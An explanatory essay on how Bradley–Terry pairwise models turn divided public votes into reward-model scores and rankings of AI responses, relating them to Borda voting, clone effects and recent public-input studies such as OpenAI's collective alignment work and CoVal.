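# Ranking acceptable AI behaviour from divided public preferences: pairwise models and their limits

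## Pairwise comparisons, scores and rankings

A pairwise comparison is a judgment of which of two things is better. Companies that build AI assistants collect large numbers of these judgments by asking people to read two responses to the same prompt (the text a user types in) and pick the better one. They then fit a statistical model, most often the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the pooled votes into one score per response. The scores rank the responses, and the companies train the assistant to produce high-scoring ones. When people disagree about how an assistant should behave, as they often do, the ranking depends on how the model combines their votes as well as on what they think.

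A user might ask an assistant whether a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions, would help the economy. The assistant can argue a position (response A), give a balanced account (response B) or decline to answer (response C). Two people who agree on every fact about basic income can still disagree about which response the assistant should give.

A preference profile lists how each share of the public orders the options. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of people order three responses A, B, C from best to worst, 35% order them B, C, A, and 25% order them C, B, A. A majority vote between two responses counts how many people put one above the other. B beats A by 60% to 40%, since only the people who rank A first put it above B. B also beats C, by 75% to 25%, and C beats A by 60% to 40%. These results fit into a single order, B, C, A, and are transitive,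 which means that if one option ranks above a second and the second above a third, the first ranks above the third. Majority results are not always transitive and can even form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

Developers never see the whole profile. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares preference data with an election. Voting theory commonly assumes that every voter ranks every candidate, but an evaluator of AI responses sees only a small, often hand-picked subset. Evaluators also need not see the same pairs as each other, and they may not resemble the wider public. Developers want a score for every possible response, including those nobody has judged, as well as a winner, so they need a model of how votes relate to scores.

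### The formula and how developers fit it

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item i a single number r_i, its scalar score, and makes the chance that one item beats another depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_i - r_j)))

Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored item a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The inverse formula converts a vote share into a gap, so a 60% share corresponds to a gap of about 0.41. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. The formula also makes the probability for one pair depend on the scores from other pairs. If B scores one point above A and A scores one point above C, the formula gives B an 88% chance of beating C, even if people asked to compare B and C directly would vote differently.

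Developers use maximum likelihood to find the scores that make the collected votes most probable. For any set of scores, the formula gives the probability of each vote cast. A computer adds up the logarithms of these probabilities and adjusts the scores until no change raises the total. At that point, each item's expected number of wins under the model equals its actual number of wins.

Suppose 100 people drawn from the profile above vote on each of the three pairs, and their votes match the public's shares exactly. B wins 135 of its 200 contests, C wins 85 and A wins 80. If the scores have to average zero, the fitted scores are 0.49 for B, -0.21 for C and -0.28 for A.

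| Pair (illustration) | Share of votes | Share under the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 60% | 68% |
| B over C | 75% | 67% |
| C over A | 60% | 52% |

The order agrees with the majority votes, but the model misses every share by about eight percentage points. The scores give C almost no lead over A, although a clear majority preferred C. These errors arise because the model has only two independent score gaps to fit three shares, so more votes would not remove them.

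### From handwriting and chess to AI

The method dates from 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* how to build a scale for qualities that have no physical measure, such as the excellence of handwriting. A person who compares the same two specimens several times does not always give the same answer. Thurstone supposed that the impression each specimen makes fluctuates, and he spaced the scale so that the impressions of any one specimen follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The more consistently the person prefers one specimen, the further apart the two lie on the scale. The method does not assume a right answer, and *Three Psychophysical Laws* explains that the law uses proportions of similar judgments, not of correct ones. Thurstone also mentioned an application to "opinions on disputed public issues".

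Ernst Zermelo arrived at the Bradley–Terry formula in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1929), where he wanted to rate chess players in tournaments in which some pairs meet more often than others. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, a commentary that dates the work a year earlier than its publisher does, explains that Zermelo fitted the players' strengths by maximum likelihood and tried the method on the New York tournament of 1924. Zermelo also proved that when all pairs meet equally often, the fitted strengths rank players in the same order as their total wins, a count closely related to the Borda score in voting theory. Lester Ford later stated the condition for a unique answer, which is that however the players are divided into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other. A player who never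 loses violates this condition, because the likelihood keeps rising as that player's strength grows without limit.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model again in 1952, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's work. Bradley was then working on food, and that September he gave a talk on taste testing, *Some Statistical Methods in Taste & Quality Evaluation*. Bradley and Terry wrote the model with positive strengths. In a passage quoted in *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*, they recommend comparing the logarithms of those strengths, which lie on a linear scale. These logarithms are the scores r_i in the formula above.

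The best-known applications to AI today are reward models and leaderboards. A reward model is a trained function that gives any response a single number as its score. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says developers usually build one by taking a language model, adding a small layer that outputs one number, and training it to score the response people chose above the one they rejected. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies this as logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to differences in reward. Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry version the most common kind of reward model.

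On a leaderboard, the items being ranked are whole AI models. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena, for instance, vote between the answers of two unnamed models, and the fitted scores rank the models. A ranking can stay the same even when people disagree a good deal about individual comparisons. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares crowdworkers with screened experts on 10,461 comparisons among six models, scoring each model by its average success instead of by a Bradley–Terry fit. The two groups disagreed substantially about individual comparisons but produced identical rankings of the six models. With ten models, the same level of disagreement changed the ranking with probability 0.86.

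Organisers of public surveys also use pairwise votes to rank statements such as proposed rules for an AI assistant. Most people find it easier to choose between two statements than to put fifty in order.

### How a score changes what an assistant does

Reward models matter more than the other uses because they change behaviour. In Lambert's outline of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a language model to follow instructions, then collects comparisons and fits a reward model. In the last stage, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for differing from the reference model, which is the language model as it was before this stage, because otherwise the adjustment would move all the probability onto the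 single top-scoring response. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty.

Training magnifies small score gaps even with the penalty. At the best trade-off between reward and penalty, the odds of B against A equal their odds in the reference model multiplied by exp((r_B - r_A)/β). *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so training magnifies a score gap ten to a hundred times. In its example, an 80/20 split becomes 99.9999% against 0.0001% at β = 0.1, if the reference model was equally likely to give either response. By the same arithmetic, a 60/40 split becomes about 98/2, and the answer that 40% of people preferred appears in roughly one in sixty conversations. The result also depends on the starting odds, and *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language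 Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that a response with zero probability in the reference model stays at zero, however much people like it. Real training only approximates this optimum, but responses also become less varied in practice. Slocum and colleagues trained a model with direct preference optimization, which has the same optimum but needs no separate reward model. When they asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, it kept reusing the same name for the doctor.

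### Noise or disagreement

A 60/40 vote can come about in very different ways. Two imaginary towns, for example, might vote between the balanced account of basic income and the argued one. In Northtown, everyone leans mildly towards the balanced account and would pick it on six days out of ten. In Southtown, 60% of people would pick it every day and 40% would never pick it. If each resident votes once, both towns split 60/40 and have the same fitted gap of 0.41. Polling more residents in the same way cannot tell the towns apart, because the fit uses only the totals. Asking the same residents twice would, because their two answers would match 52% of the time in Northtown and always in Southtown.

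Averaging makes sense in Northtown, where the votes are noisy readings of one shared judgment. Southtown has no shared judgment to estimate, so a developer who trains on the gap there has sided with the larger group, perhaps without noticing. Thurstone designed his law for the repeated judgments of a single observer, and thought it safe to extend to many people judging handwriting "if the group is not split in some curious way". We should expect a split over basic income. Dai and Fleisig observe that RLHF research has nonetheless focused almost entirely on generalising to new responses, which is reasonable only if evaluators have no disagreements that matter.

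Researchers dispute how much of the disagreement in real data is noise. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% rate of disagreement between raters in HH-RLHF, a widely used comparison dataset, and note that much of it is thought to be random. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reached a different conclusion after examining disputed comparisons by hand. In the two datasets it studied, 39% and 24% of examples showed diverging preferences, and more than three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt, on which people have real and differing tastes. This is good evidence against treating all dissent as error, but weaker evidence about political questions, because most of the differences were over style and only 4% to 5% of the disputed cases were about whether to comply or refuse.

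The same study tested how reward models handle divided votes. Developers often keep only the majority's choice for each pair, which removes the disagreement from the training data. Zhang and colleagues also trained Bradley–Terry reward models on every individual vote, but those models still scored one response above the other by about as much on divided examples as on examples where people agreed.

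Some votes may express no preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, when Philip Converse found that many people asked the same political question months apart gave answers that looked close to random. In their analysis of ratings, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict for 18.6% of prompts on whether content was harmful. They recommend putting the same item to the same person again, which is the test that separates the two towns. This test can't detect when people interpret a question differently. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean informative and someone who takes it to mean comforting can each answer consistently, and disagree only because they are answering different questions.

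A developer cannot recover the missing information through better analysis of the votes either. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates a result by Qin and colleagues that no finite set of pairwise preferences determines how preferences are distributed among people who differ, and that identifying the distribution requires rankings of at least three responses. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response one score for everybody instead of estimating this distribution, so the scores can be the same whether the public is unsure or divided.

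## How public judgments about AI behaviour are collected and how far they divide

A developer who wants to know how the public thinks an assistant should behave has to decide whom to ask, what to show them and who writes the options. Some organisers show people complete responses to a prompt, the same kind of material used to train reward models. Others show short statements about how AI should behave in general. Recent exercises of both kinds found a good deal of agreement, but some had little chance of detecting certain kinds of disagreement.

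### Ranking whole responses

OpenAI tested its Model Spec, the document that sets out how it wants its models to behave, by asking people to judge complete responses. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gave the results of a study of about the same size, with participants from 19 countries. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, which OpenAI had picked because people might reasonably differ over the right answer. They ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their rankings, without reading the Model Spec itself.

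A person who ranks four responses makes six pairwise comparisons at once, one for each pair. The ranking also shows that person's full order of preference among the four, which single votes from different people do not.

To compare these rankings with its own rules, OpenAI built a Model Spec Ranker, an AI model that is given the Model Spec and ranks the same four responses by how well they follow it. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty about uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around what OpenAI calls speech boundaries: political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

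The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Model Spec's rules. Different readings of a rule can produce different rankings, and OpenAI gives the example of the rule that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. The ranker had also been trained earlier on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training and would have appeared even under rather different rules. Running the ranker without the Model Spec and measuring how far agreement fell would help to settle this. The figure is also weak evidence of how far participants disagreed with each other.

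### From rankings to rules

OpenAI used the disagreements between the ranker and the participants to propose changes to the Model Spec in two ways. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted a change and tested whether it brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the second, a researcher read the answers and drafted changes, and a model checked them against the participants' written explanations. The researcher sometimes caught things the automated version missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that people would want the assistant to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so it can't be sure they would have endorsed them.

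One change OpenAI adopted concerned political content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the study, compares the old and new wording, and the new wording appears in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec. That version (OpenAI, 2025) allows political content for an unspecified or broad audience, whatever the topic, party or politician, as long as it does not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. For instance, the assistant may write a persuasive speech for a candidate. The October version also has an example relevant to the gap over pseudoscience, in which the assistant argues that "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people is harmful, and a refusal counts as a violation.

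OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals. Many participants wanted more political content tailored to particular people, and a large share supported erotica for consenting adults. According to OwnYourAI and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI rejected tailored political content because it could be used to target individuals on a large scale, and postponed allowing erotica until it had done more work on safeguards. Both restrictions remained in the October version, although OpenAI wrote there that it was exploring how to allow erotica in age-appropriate settings.

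The decision on political targeting shows a weakness in judging responses one prompt at a time. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a 41-year-old father of two asks the assistant to change his mind about a candidate. A reply tailored to him looks helpful, since he asked for it. OpenAI forbids it because anyone could otherwise get round the ban on political targeting by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. Someone comparing four replies to one user has no reason to think about this, and OpenAI concedes that its study measured individual preferences without necessarily accounting for such wider effects. But a company could use the same argument to dismiss almost any preference it disliked. Explaining the risk to participants and asking them again would be more convincing.

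OpenAI's staff make the final decision. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that people from several departments approve the updates, with public feedback as one of the inputs. OpenAI said in the August study that it was less likely to adopt a change to a rule with higher authority. It clarified the rule on political targeting in response to public feedback but did not relax it. That rule has the highest level of authority, "root", which neither users nor developers can override.

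### Asking people for their reasons

A ranking shows which response someone prefers but not why. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the criteria that participants in OpenAI's study had rated and written. After ranking the responses, each participant saw six possible criteria for a good answer and rated each from -10 to 10. A positive rating meant the model should do what the criterion described, a negative rating meant it should avoid doing so, and the size of the rating showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, which nobody else saw. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria, or about 15 per prompt.

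One of the prompts asked whether universal basic income would help the US economy. On average, participants wanted the model to present arguments on both sides and did not want it to take a clear, one-sided stance. The dataset's example gives only the sign of the average, so it doesn't show how many people wanted a stance. One participant asked the model to stay neutral unless the evidence was overwhelming, a reasonable position that a choice between a balanced answer and a one-sided one would miss.

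Hitzig and colleagues turn the criteria into a score in two ways. With the full list, called CoVal-full, a response earns points for each criterion it meets:

points = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

A response's score is its total points divided by the highest total any response could reach. Each criterion's weight is the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so sixteen people count for twice as much as one. In an invented example, a criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10 contributes 10 points, while one that sixteen people rated 4 on average contributes only 8. Averaging can also hide disagreement. If ten people rate a criterion at 8 and ten rate it at -8, it contributes nothing, just like a criterion that nobody cares about.

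The shorter list, CoVal-core, keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that do not conflict. A response's score is the share of these criteria it meets. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants. Conflicts are also hard to remove. For a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", the list included instructions to avoid expressing personal opinions and to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would regard the second instruction as a moral opinion, whether or not they share it.

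### Why the scores fit crowds better than individuals

A validation study tested the scores on new responses to 140 of the prompts. Of its 982 participants, 685 had taken part in the original study and 297 were newcomers from 31 countries. They ranked three responses per prompt: the one favoured in the original study, a rewrite that aimed to meet more of the criteria, and a rewrite that aimed only to be clearer and more helpful. When two responses had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, whether they were returning or new. They did so more often when the gap in scores was larger, much as the Bradley–Terry formula implies.

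The scores agreed more closely with the crowd as a whole. Hitzig and colleagues ranked the responses by the average position participants gave them, which is itself a voting rule, and compared this ranking with the scores. The two agreed on 75% of pairs for CoVal-full and 76% for CoVal-core.

The crowd figure is higher because averaging removes the dissenters. Suppose, as an illustration, that every pair splits people 70/30 and the score picks the crowd's favourite on 75% of pairs. On those pairs it agrees with 70% of individuals, and on the remaining quarter it agrees with 30%. Overall it predicts individual choices 60% of the time:

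0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%

If participants split 70/30 on every pair, even a score that always picked the majority's choice would match only 70% of their judgments. The published figures are therefore compatible with deep disagreement among participants. The real splits may be more even than 70/30, because a score is most likely to miss the majority's choice when participants are almost evenly divided.

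If people split 70/30 between two options, two of them picked at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A score that predicts choices 60% of the time therefore does about as well as using one person's choice to predict another's. Hitzig and colleagues measured how often raters agreed, but they show it as a line on a chart without stating the number.

On the original four responses, the scores matched the crowd on only 61% of pairs with the full list and 58% with the short one. This is surprising because the people who wrote the criteria had just read those responses. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of responses are not straightforward to compare, but the original responses had a wider range of scores, which should have made them easier to rank. The 75% figure may be partly due to the new responses, one of which a language model had rewritten to fit the criteria.

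### Ranking statements

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for the public to influence technology, asked 1,000 Americans to vote on statements instead of responses. Its *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes how participants compared two statements at a time, each naming something that people might want to ensure so that AI is safe for the public. Participants could also add statements for others to vote on, and they supplied 44 of the 136, while the organisers wrote the other 92. The organisation also worked with Anthropic on Collective Constitutional AI, which drew up rules for an assistant from public votes.

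The voting took place on All Our Ideas, a website for surveys of this kind. Salganik and Levy (2012), in *Wiki surveys*, explain the method behind it. A statistical model first estimates how much each person values each item. The score of an item is then its estimated chance of beating a randomly chosen item for a randomly chosen person, on a scale from 0 to 100. In symbols, if θ_j,i is the value that person j gives to item i, then

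score of i = 100 × average of Φ(θ_j,i - θ_j,k)

where the average runs over all people j and all other items k. The function Φ turns a gap in value into a probability, using the normal curve where the Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic one. No gap gives 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 84%. Voting theorists call the average share of people who prefer an option to a randomly drawn alternative its Borda score, and this is an estimate of it.

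Nobody votes on every pair, so the model estimates most of the values. When New York City used the site to gather ideas for its sustainability plan, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses, or about 22 each, on a pool that began with 25 ideas and attracted 464 suggestions. Salganik and Levy assume that the values people give to any one item follow a normal curve. The model bases a frequent voter's estimates largely on their own votes and keeps an infrequent voter's estimates close to everyone else's. The assumption is sensible for items on which most people hold middling views, but it fits less well when an item divides people into two camps, because a normal curve has a single peak.

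The top statement in the American survey, with a score of 67, expressed concern about people relying too heavily on AI they do not understand. A call for sufficient regulation came next with 66, and a call to get rid of regulations came last. The Collective Intelligence Project describes the score as a ratio of wins to losses, but 67 makes more sense as a 67% chance of winning, or about two wins for every loss.

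The organisers concluded that people "categorically reject" a Wild West approach to AI. The votes put regulation well ahead of its opposite, but a pairwise vote measures priority more directly than approval. Someone who mildly favoured lighter regulation but cared more about misinformation would also have voted against the last-placed statement most of the time. A statement's score also depends on the other statements in the pool, and adding weak ones would have raised it, so a score of 67 does not mean that 67% of Americans support the statement.

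### Who writes the options

People can only choose among the options they are given. Salganik and Levy cite an experiment on what people value in a job. Almost everyone picked one of five answers when researchers offered them, but nearly 60% gave an answer outside those five when asked to respond in their own words.

The American survey shows something similar. Participants wrote about a third of the statements but all of the top five. If authorship made no difference, the chance of this would be about three in a thousand. Another possible explanation is that statements added partway through received fewer votes, which makes extreme scores more likely. The result still suggests that the organisers' list missed some of what people cared about most.

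The organisers also removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and statements they could not act on. Their example of the last kind was a statement that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". This is a coherent opinion, but nobody could vote for it once the organisers had removed it.

When people compare complete responses, a language model has usually written them. OpenAI prompted a model to imagine different views of the ideal answer and write responses that fitted them, which gave participants something to disagree about. Simply asking a model for several answers produces less variety. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that a model's default responses are so alike that they limit what developers can learn about people's preferences. The researchers found that sampling responses to differ from each other made diverse preferences easier to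 learn. The paper also introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of people's preferences in English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi.

The basic-income question shows why the responses need to vary. If all four give a balanced account, people who want the assistant to argue a position can't express that preference. They will vote on length or tone, and the results may look like broad agreement that the assistant should be balanced.

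### Who answers, and which groups disagree

The American survey's sample matched the census by gender, age, income and region, so it represents one country better than OpenAI's study represents the world. About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population, and all participants could read English. OpenAI acknowledges that its selection criteria introduced bias. The American sample also had a gap, because the organisers did not list political party among the characteristics they matched, even though several statements concerned regulation.

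CoVal's participants came from 19 countries, and an average of about 17 people contributed to each prompt. That is less than one person per country, so the data cannot show how countries divide on a particular prompt.

Even with enough people, a vote may be divided because people waver, as in Northtown, or because they hold different fixed opinions, as in Southtown. Fixed opinions may or may not vary by group. Suppose that two countries of equal size vote on a pair of responses and the combined result is 70/30. If opinions are fixed, both countries might split 70/30, or the first might split 90/10 and the second 50/50. The table shows how often two answers would match in each case.

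| Cause of the 70/30 vote (illustration) | Same person asked twice | Two people from the same country | Two people from different countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Fixed opinions, same split in both countries | 100% | 58% | 58% |
| Fixed opinions, 90/10 and 50/50 | 100% | 66% | 50% |

Two people picked at random from the combined population agree 58% of the time in every row. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating a question. Having someone rank four responses can't replace this, because the six pairwise comparisons implied by a ranking are always consistent with each other. In the validation study for CoVal, 685 people returned to prompts they had seen before, but only one of the earlier responses reappeared, alongside two new rewrites, so nobody judged the same pair twice.

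To find out whether groups differ, organisers need many people from each group to judge the same responses. The Community Alignment dataset partly meets this need. Its documentation lists about 200,000 comparisons from more than 3,000 people, and 66% of the comparisons in the version described in the paper are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, but ten is a small sample for any one prompt. If the public splits 70/30 between two responses, a random group of ten will fail to give the more popular one a majority about 15% of the time. Researchers can pool many prompts to find out whether speakers of two languages tend to want different things from an assistant, but they need larger groups to identify the particular answers on which those speakers disagree.

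## How a Bradley–Terry fit turns divided votes into a ranking

A Bradley–Terry fit gives each response one score, however deeply people disagree about the responses. Any procedure that turns conflicting votes into a single ranking is in effect a voting rule, and under ideal conditions this one ranks responses by their Borda scores, meaning their average share of the vote against the alternatives. The conditions are that votes are unlimited and spread evenly across all pairs of responses, and that each response's score can be set independently of the scores of similar responses.

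### Why the fit ranks by Borda score

Write p_ij for the share of people who prefer response i to response j, and σ(x) for 1/(1 + exp(-x)), the Bradley–Terry curve. Maximising the likelihood of the votes is the same as minimising its negative logarithm, called the loss. When every pair gets the same number of votes, the loss is proportional to

L = -Σ p_ij × log σ(r_i - r_j)

where the sum counts each pair of responses in both directions.

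At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to every score is zero. The pair i and j contributes two terms to the derivative for r_i. The votes for i contribute -p_ij × (1 - σ(r_i - r_j)), and the votes for j contribute (1 - p_ij) × σ(r_i - r_j). Together they come to

σ(r_i - r_j) - p_ij

which is the share of votes the model predicts for i minus the share i actually received. Adding these differences over all of i's opponents and setting the total to zero gives

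Σ σ(r_i - r_j) = Σ p_ij

Dividing both sides by the number of opponents turns the right-hand side into i's Borda score. The model can therefore be wrong about every pair and still get each response's average right, as it did with the 40/35/25 profile earlier.

It remains to show that a higher average means a higher score. The left-hand side leaves out i itself, so it is a slightly different function for each response. We can fix this by adding to both sides the half-win that each response would get in a contest against itself. The left-hand side is then f(r_i), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t - r_k) over all responses k. Each term rises with t, so f does too. Since every response gets the same extra half-win, a response with more wins than another must have the higher score.

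Developers often add a penalty on large scores so that a response that wins every vote still gets a finite score. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the actual average then equals the predicted average plus λ × r_i, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This sum also rises with r_i, so ranking by score still gives the Borda order.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the condition that predicted wins equal actual wins from Zermelo through Bradley, Terry and Ford. These early versions assumed that the results came from a Bradley–Terry model. Anderson and colleagues (2009) stated the link to Borda voting in nearly its present form, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, restated it for AI training. They studied votes that depend on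 information the reward model isn't given, such as who cast them.

The early assumption suits chess players, but a divided public like Southtown's has no shared judgment for the fit to estimate, so the same arithmetic determines whose preferences prevail. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues more generally that every preference-training objective implies a rule for collective decisions.

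### How a reworded answer can reverse a majority

Suppose, as an illustration, that 60% of people prefer an argued answer about basic income (A) to a balanced one (B), and the other 40% prefer B. With only these two responses, the fit puts A 0.41 ahead. The developer then adds C, a slightly worse rewording of B. Everyone prefers B to C, and the people who wanted balance would still take the clumsy version over A. So 60% order the responses A, B, C, and 40% order them B, C, A. The Borda scores are:

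- A: (60% + 60%)/2 = 0.60
- B: (40% + 100%)/2 = 0.70
- C: (40% + 0%)/2 = 0.20

B now leads, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. When the scores are set to average zero, the fit gives B 0.62, A 0.31 and C -0.93. The 0.31 gap between B and A implies that B would beat A 58% of the time, but the true figure is 40%.

| Pair (illustration) | Share of votes | Share under the fitted model |
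|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

B gains because it wins every vote against C, whereas A wins only 60%. The votes against C raise B's average from 40% to 70% and leave A's at 60%.

Training would turn this into a large change in behaviour. With β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, as before, the assistant would give the argued answer in about 98% of conversations without C, but the balanced answer in about 95% once C is added.

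A is also the first choice of an outright majority, so it is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. Critics of the Borda rule have long pointed out that it can rank another option above the Condorcet winner, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists this among the failures that reward models inherit.

Adding more rewordings overturns larger majorities. If the developer adds k rewordings and everyone prefers B to each one, B overtakes A whenever A's majority is smaller than (k + 1)/(k + 2). One rewording overturns any majority below two thirds, and eight overturn any majority below 90%. The rewordings have to be noticeably worse than B. With one rewording, C, and a 60/40 split in A's favour, B takes the lead only if more than 80% of people prefer it to C. If people found B and C equally good and chose between them at random,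 A would stay ahead.

The number of votes on each pair also affects the ranking. Suppose the public and the three responses stay the same, but the organisers collect ten times as many votes on A against B as on either of the other pairs. The fit now puts A about 0.31 ahead of B, reversing the earlier result. Giving each pair the same number of votes is therefore a substantive choice, since an organiser could just as reasonably collect more votes on the pairs that matter most. With unequal numbers, the fit no longer has to follow the Borda order.

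Arrow's theorem shows that some dependence on the list of options is hard to avoid in any ranking rule, but it is especially awkward here because a language model usually writes the options. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites Dai and Fleisig for the further difficulty that the model changes as the data comes in. A Borda score measures a response against a randomly drawn alternative, and the model generates different alternatives after each round of training.

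### Near-duplicates and a weighted fit

Voting theorists call near-copies of a candidate clones, and a rule is independent of clones if adding them cannot change which group of similar candidates wins. Procaccia and colleagues adapt this idea to reward models. Their definition covers the scores of all the responses as well as the winner. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance, there is a distance small enough that adding a response within that distance of an existing one has two effects:

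- the new response and the one it resembles get scores that differ by no more than the tolerance
- the score of every response that was already there moves by no more than the tolerance

Developers can measure the distance between two responses with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts and are similar for similar texts. The definition assumes that vote shares match the public's exactly, because otherwise a new response might change the scores just by adding data.

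The standard fit fails this test even when the added response is an exact copy of an existing one. Procaccia and colleagues describe a population of three groups that vote with some noise. Response a gets 64% of the votes against b but only 45% against c, while b gets 64% against c. Among these three, a has the highest Borda score. Adding a copy of c moves b ahead of a, because the copy is another opponent that b usually beats and a usually loses to.

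Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that resemble others. They treat all possible responses as points in a space, and a response's weight is the share of that space that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the dataset. The developer then multiplies each pair's term in the loss by the weights of both responses, and weights the penalty on large scores in the same way. In their example, points at three corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A fourth point placed very close to one of the points with weight 0.375 gets a weight of about 0.395, and its neighbour's weight falls to 0.025. The weights of the other two points change by less than 0.04. They prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones and that it ranks responses by their weighted average win rates.

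Applying the method to the basic-income illustration shows how much this guarantee depends on its assumptions. Suppose A and B start with half the weight each, and B shares its half equally with C when C is added. If each response again counts half a win against itself, A has a weighted win rate of 0.55 both before and after. If people choose between B and C at random, B stays at 0.45 and A keeps its lead. But if everyone prefers B to C, B's rate rises to 0.575 and it still overtakes A. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the value people place on a response changes smoothly with its position in the space and that votes are noisy, so near-identical responses split the vote almost evenly. A small mistake that makes a response lose nearly every comparison breaks that assumption. With these weights, A stays ahead in the weighted fit as long as fewer than 90% of people prefer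 B to C, compared with 80% in the ordinary fit.

Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on text. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and then play three types of reader, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. They trained reward models on two sets of simulated votes, one of which included extra near-duplicate descriptions. Adding the near-duplicates changed the top-scoring topic from romance to art with the standard fit, but with the weighted fit the three topics' average scores stayed roughly the same.

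This shows that the problem can occur in a trained neural network as well as in theory, but it is little evidence of how often it occurs, because the readers were simulated and there was only one prompt. Procaccia and colleagues caution that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" might not fall into such distinct categories. Their theory also requires many votes on every pair, whereas a newly generated response often appears in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar responses and pooling their votes.

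Near-duplicates are likely in real data because a language model's default answers are so alike. Halpern and colleagues note that the weighted fit still relies on someone choosing how to measure similarity. That choice can be contentious. For example, two answers about basic income might differ only in one sentence endorsing the policy, and an embedding could place them close together even though that sentence is what people disagree about.

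### Compromise answers and bland answers

The balanced account looks like a poor winner in the illustration because C is only a worse copy of it. If C were instead a refusal to answer and people voted the same way, 40% would prefer no answer to the argued one, while nobody would rank the balanced account last. Many people would then accept the balanced account as a fair compromise, even though a majority prefers the argued answer to it.

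The votes are identical in the two cases, so the fit gives identical scores, but the votes on C add more information when C is a refusal. Someone who ranks a refusal above A finds A worse than getting nothing, while ranking a clumsy copy of B above A mostly repeats the preference for B over A. A developer can tell these cases apart only by looking at the responses.

The refusal example is close to the usual argument for Borda. Halpern and colleagues explain that the rule rewards responses that many people find acceptable compared with many alternatives. It therefore tends to choose compromises that no group strongly objects to, and to demote polarising responses. This is attractive in an assistant that has to serve people who disagree. Maskin's defence of Borda belongs to the same tradition.

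A simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how strong the demotion can be. They gave each option a position between 0 and 1. Everyone valued options below 0.8 at their position. Half the simulated people valued options from 0.8 upwards at twice their position, and the other half valued them at zero. The scores from a standard fit closely followed the Borda scores. By the definition of the Borda score, an option at 0.9 scores 0.5, the same as an option at 0.4, although half the people value it more than four times as highly. An option just below 0.8, which nobody dislikes, scores about 0.9.

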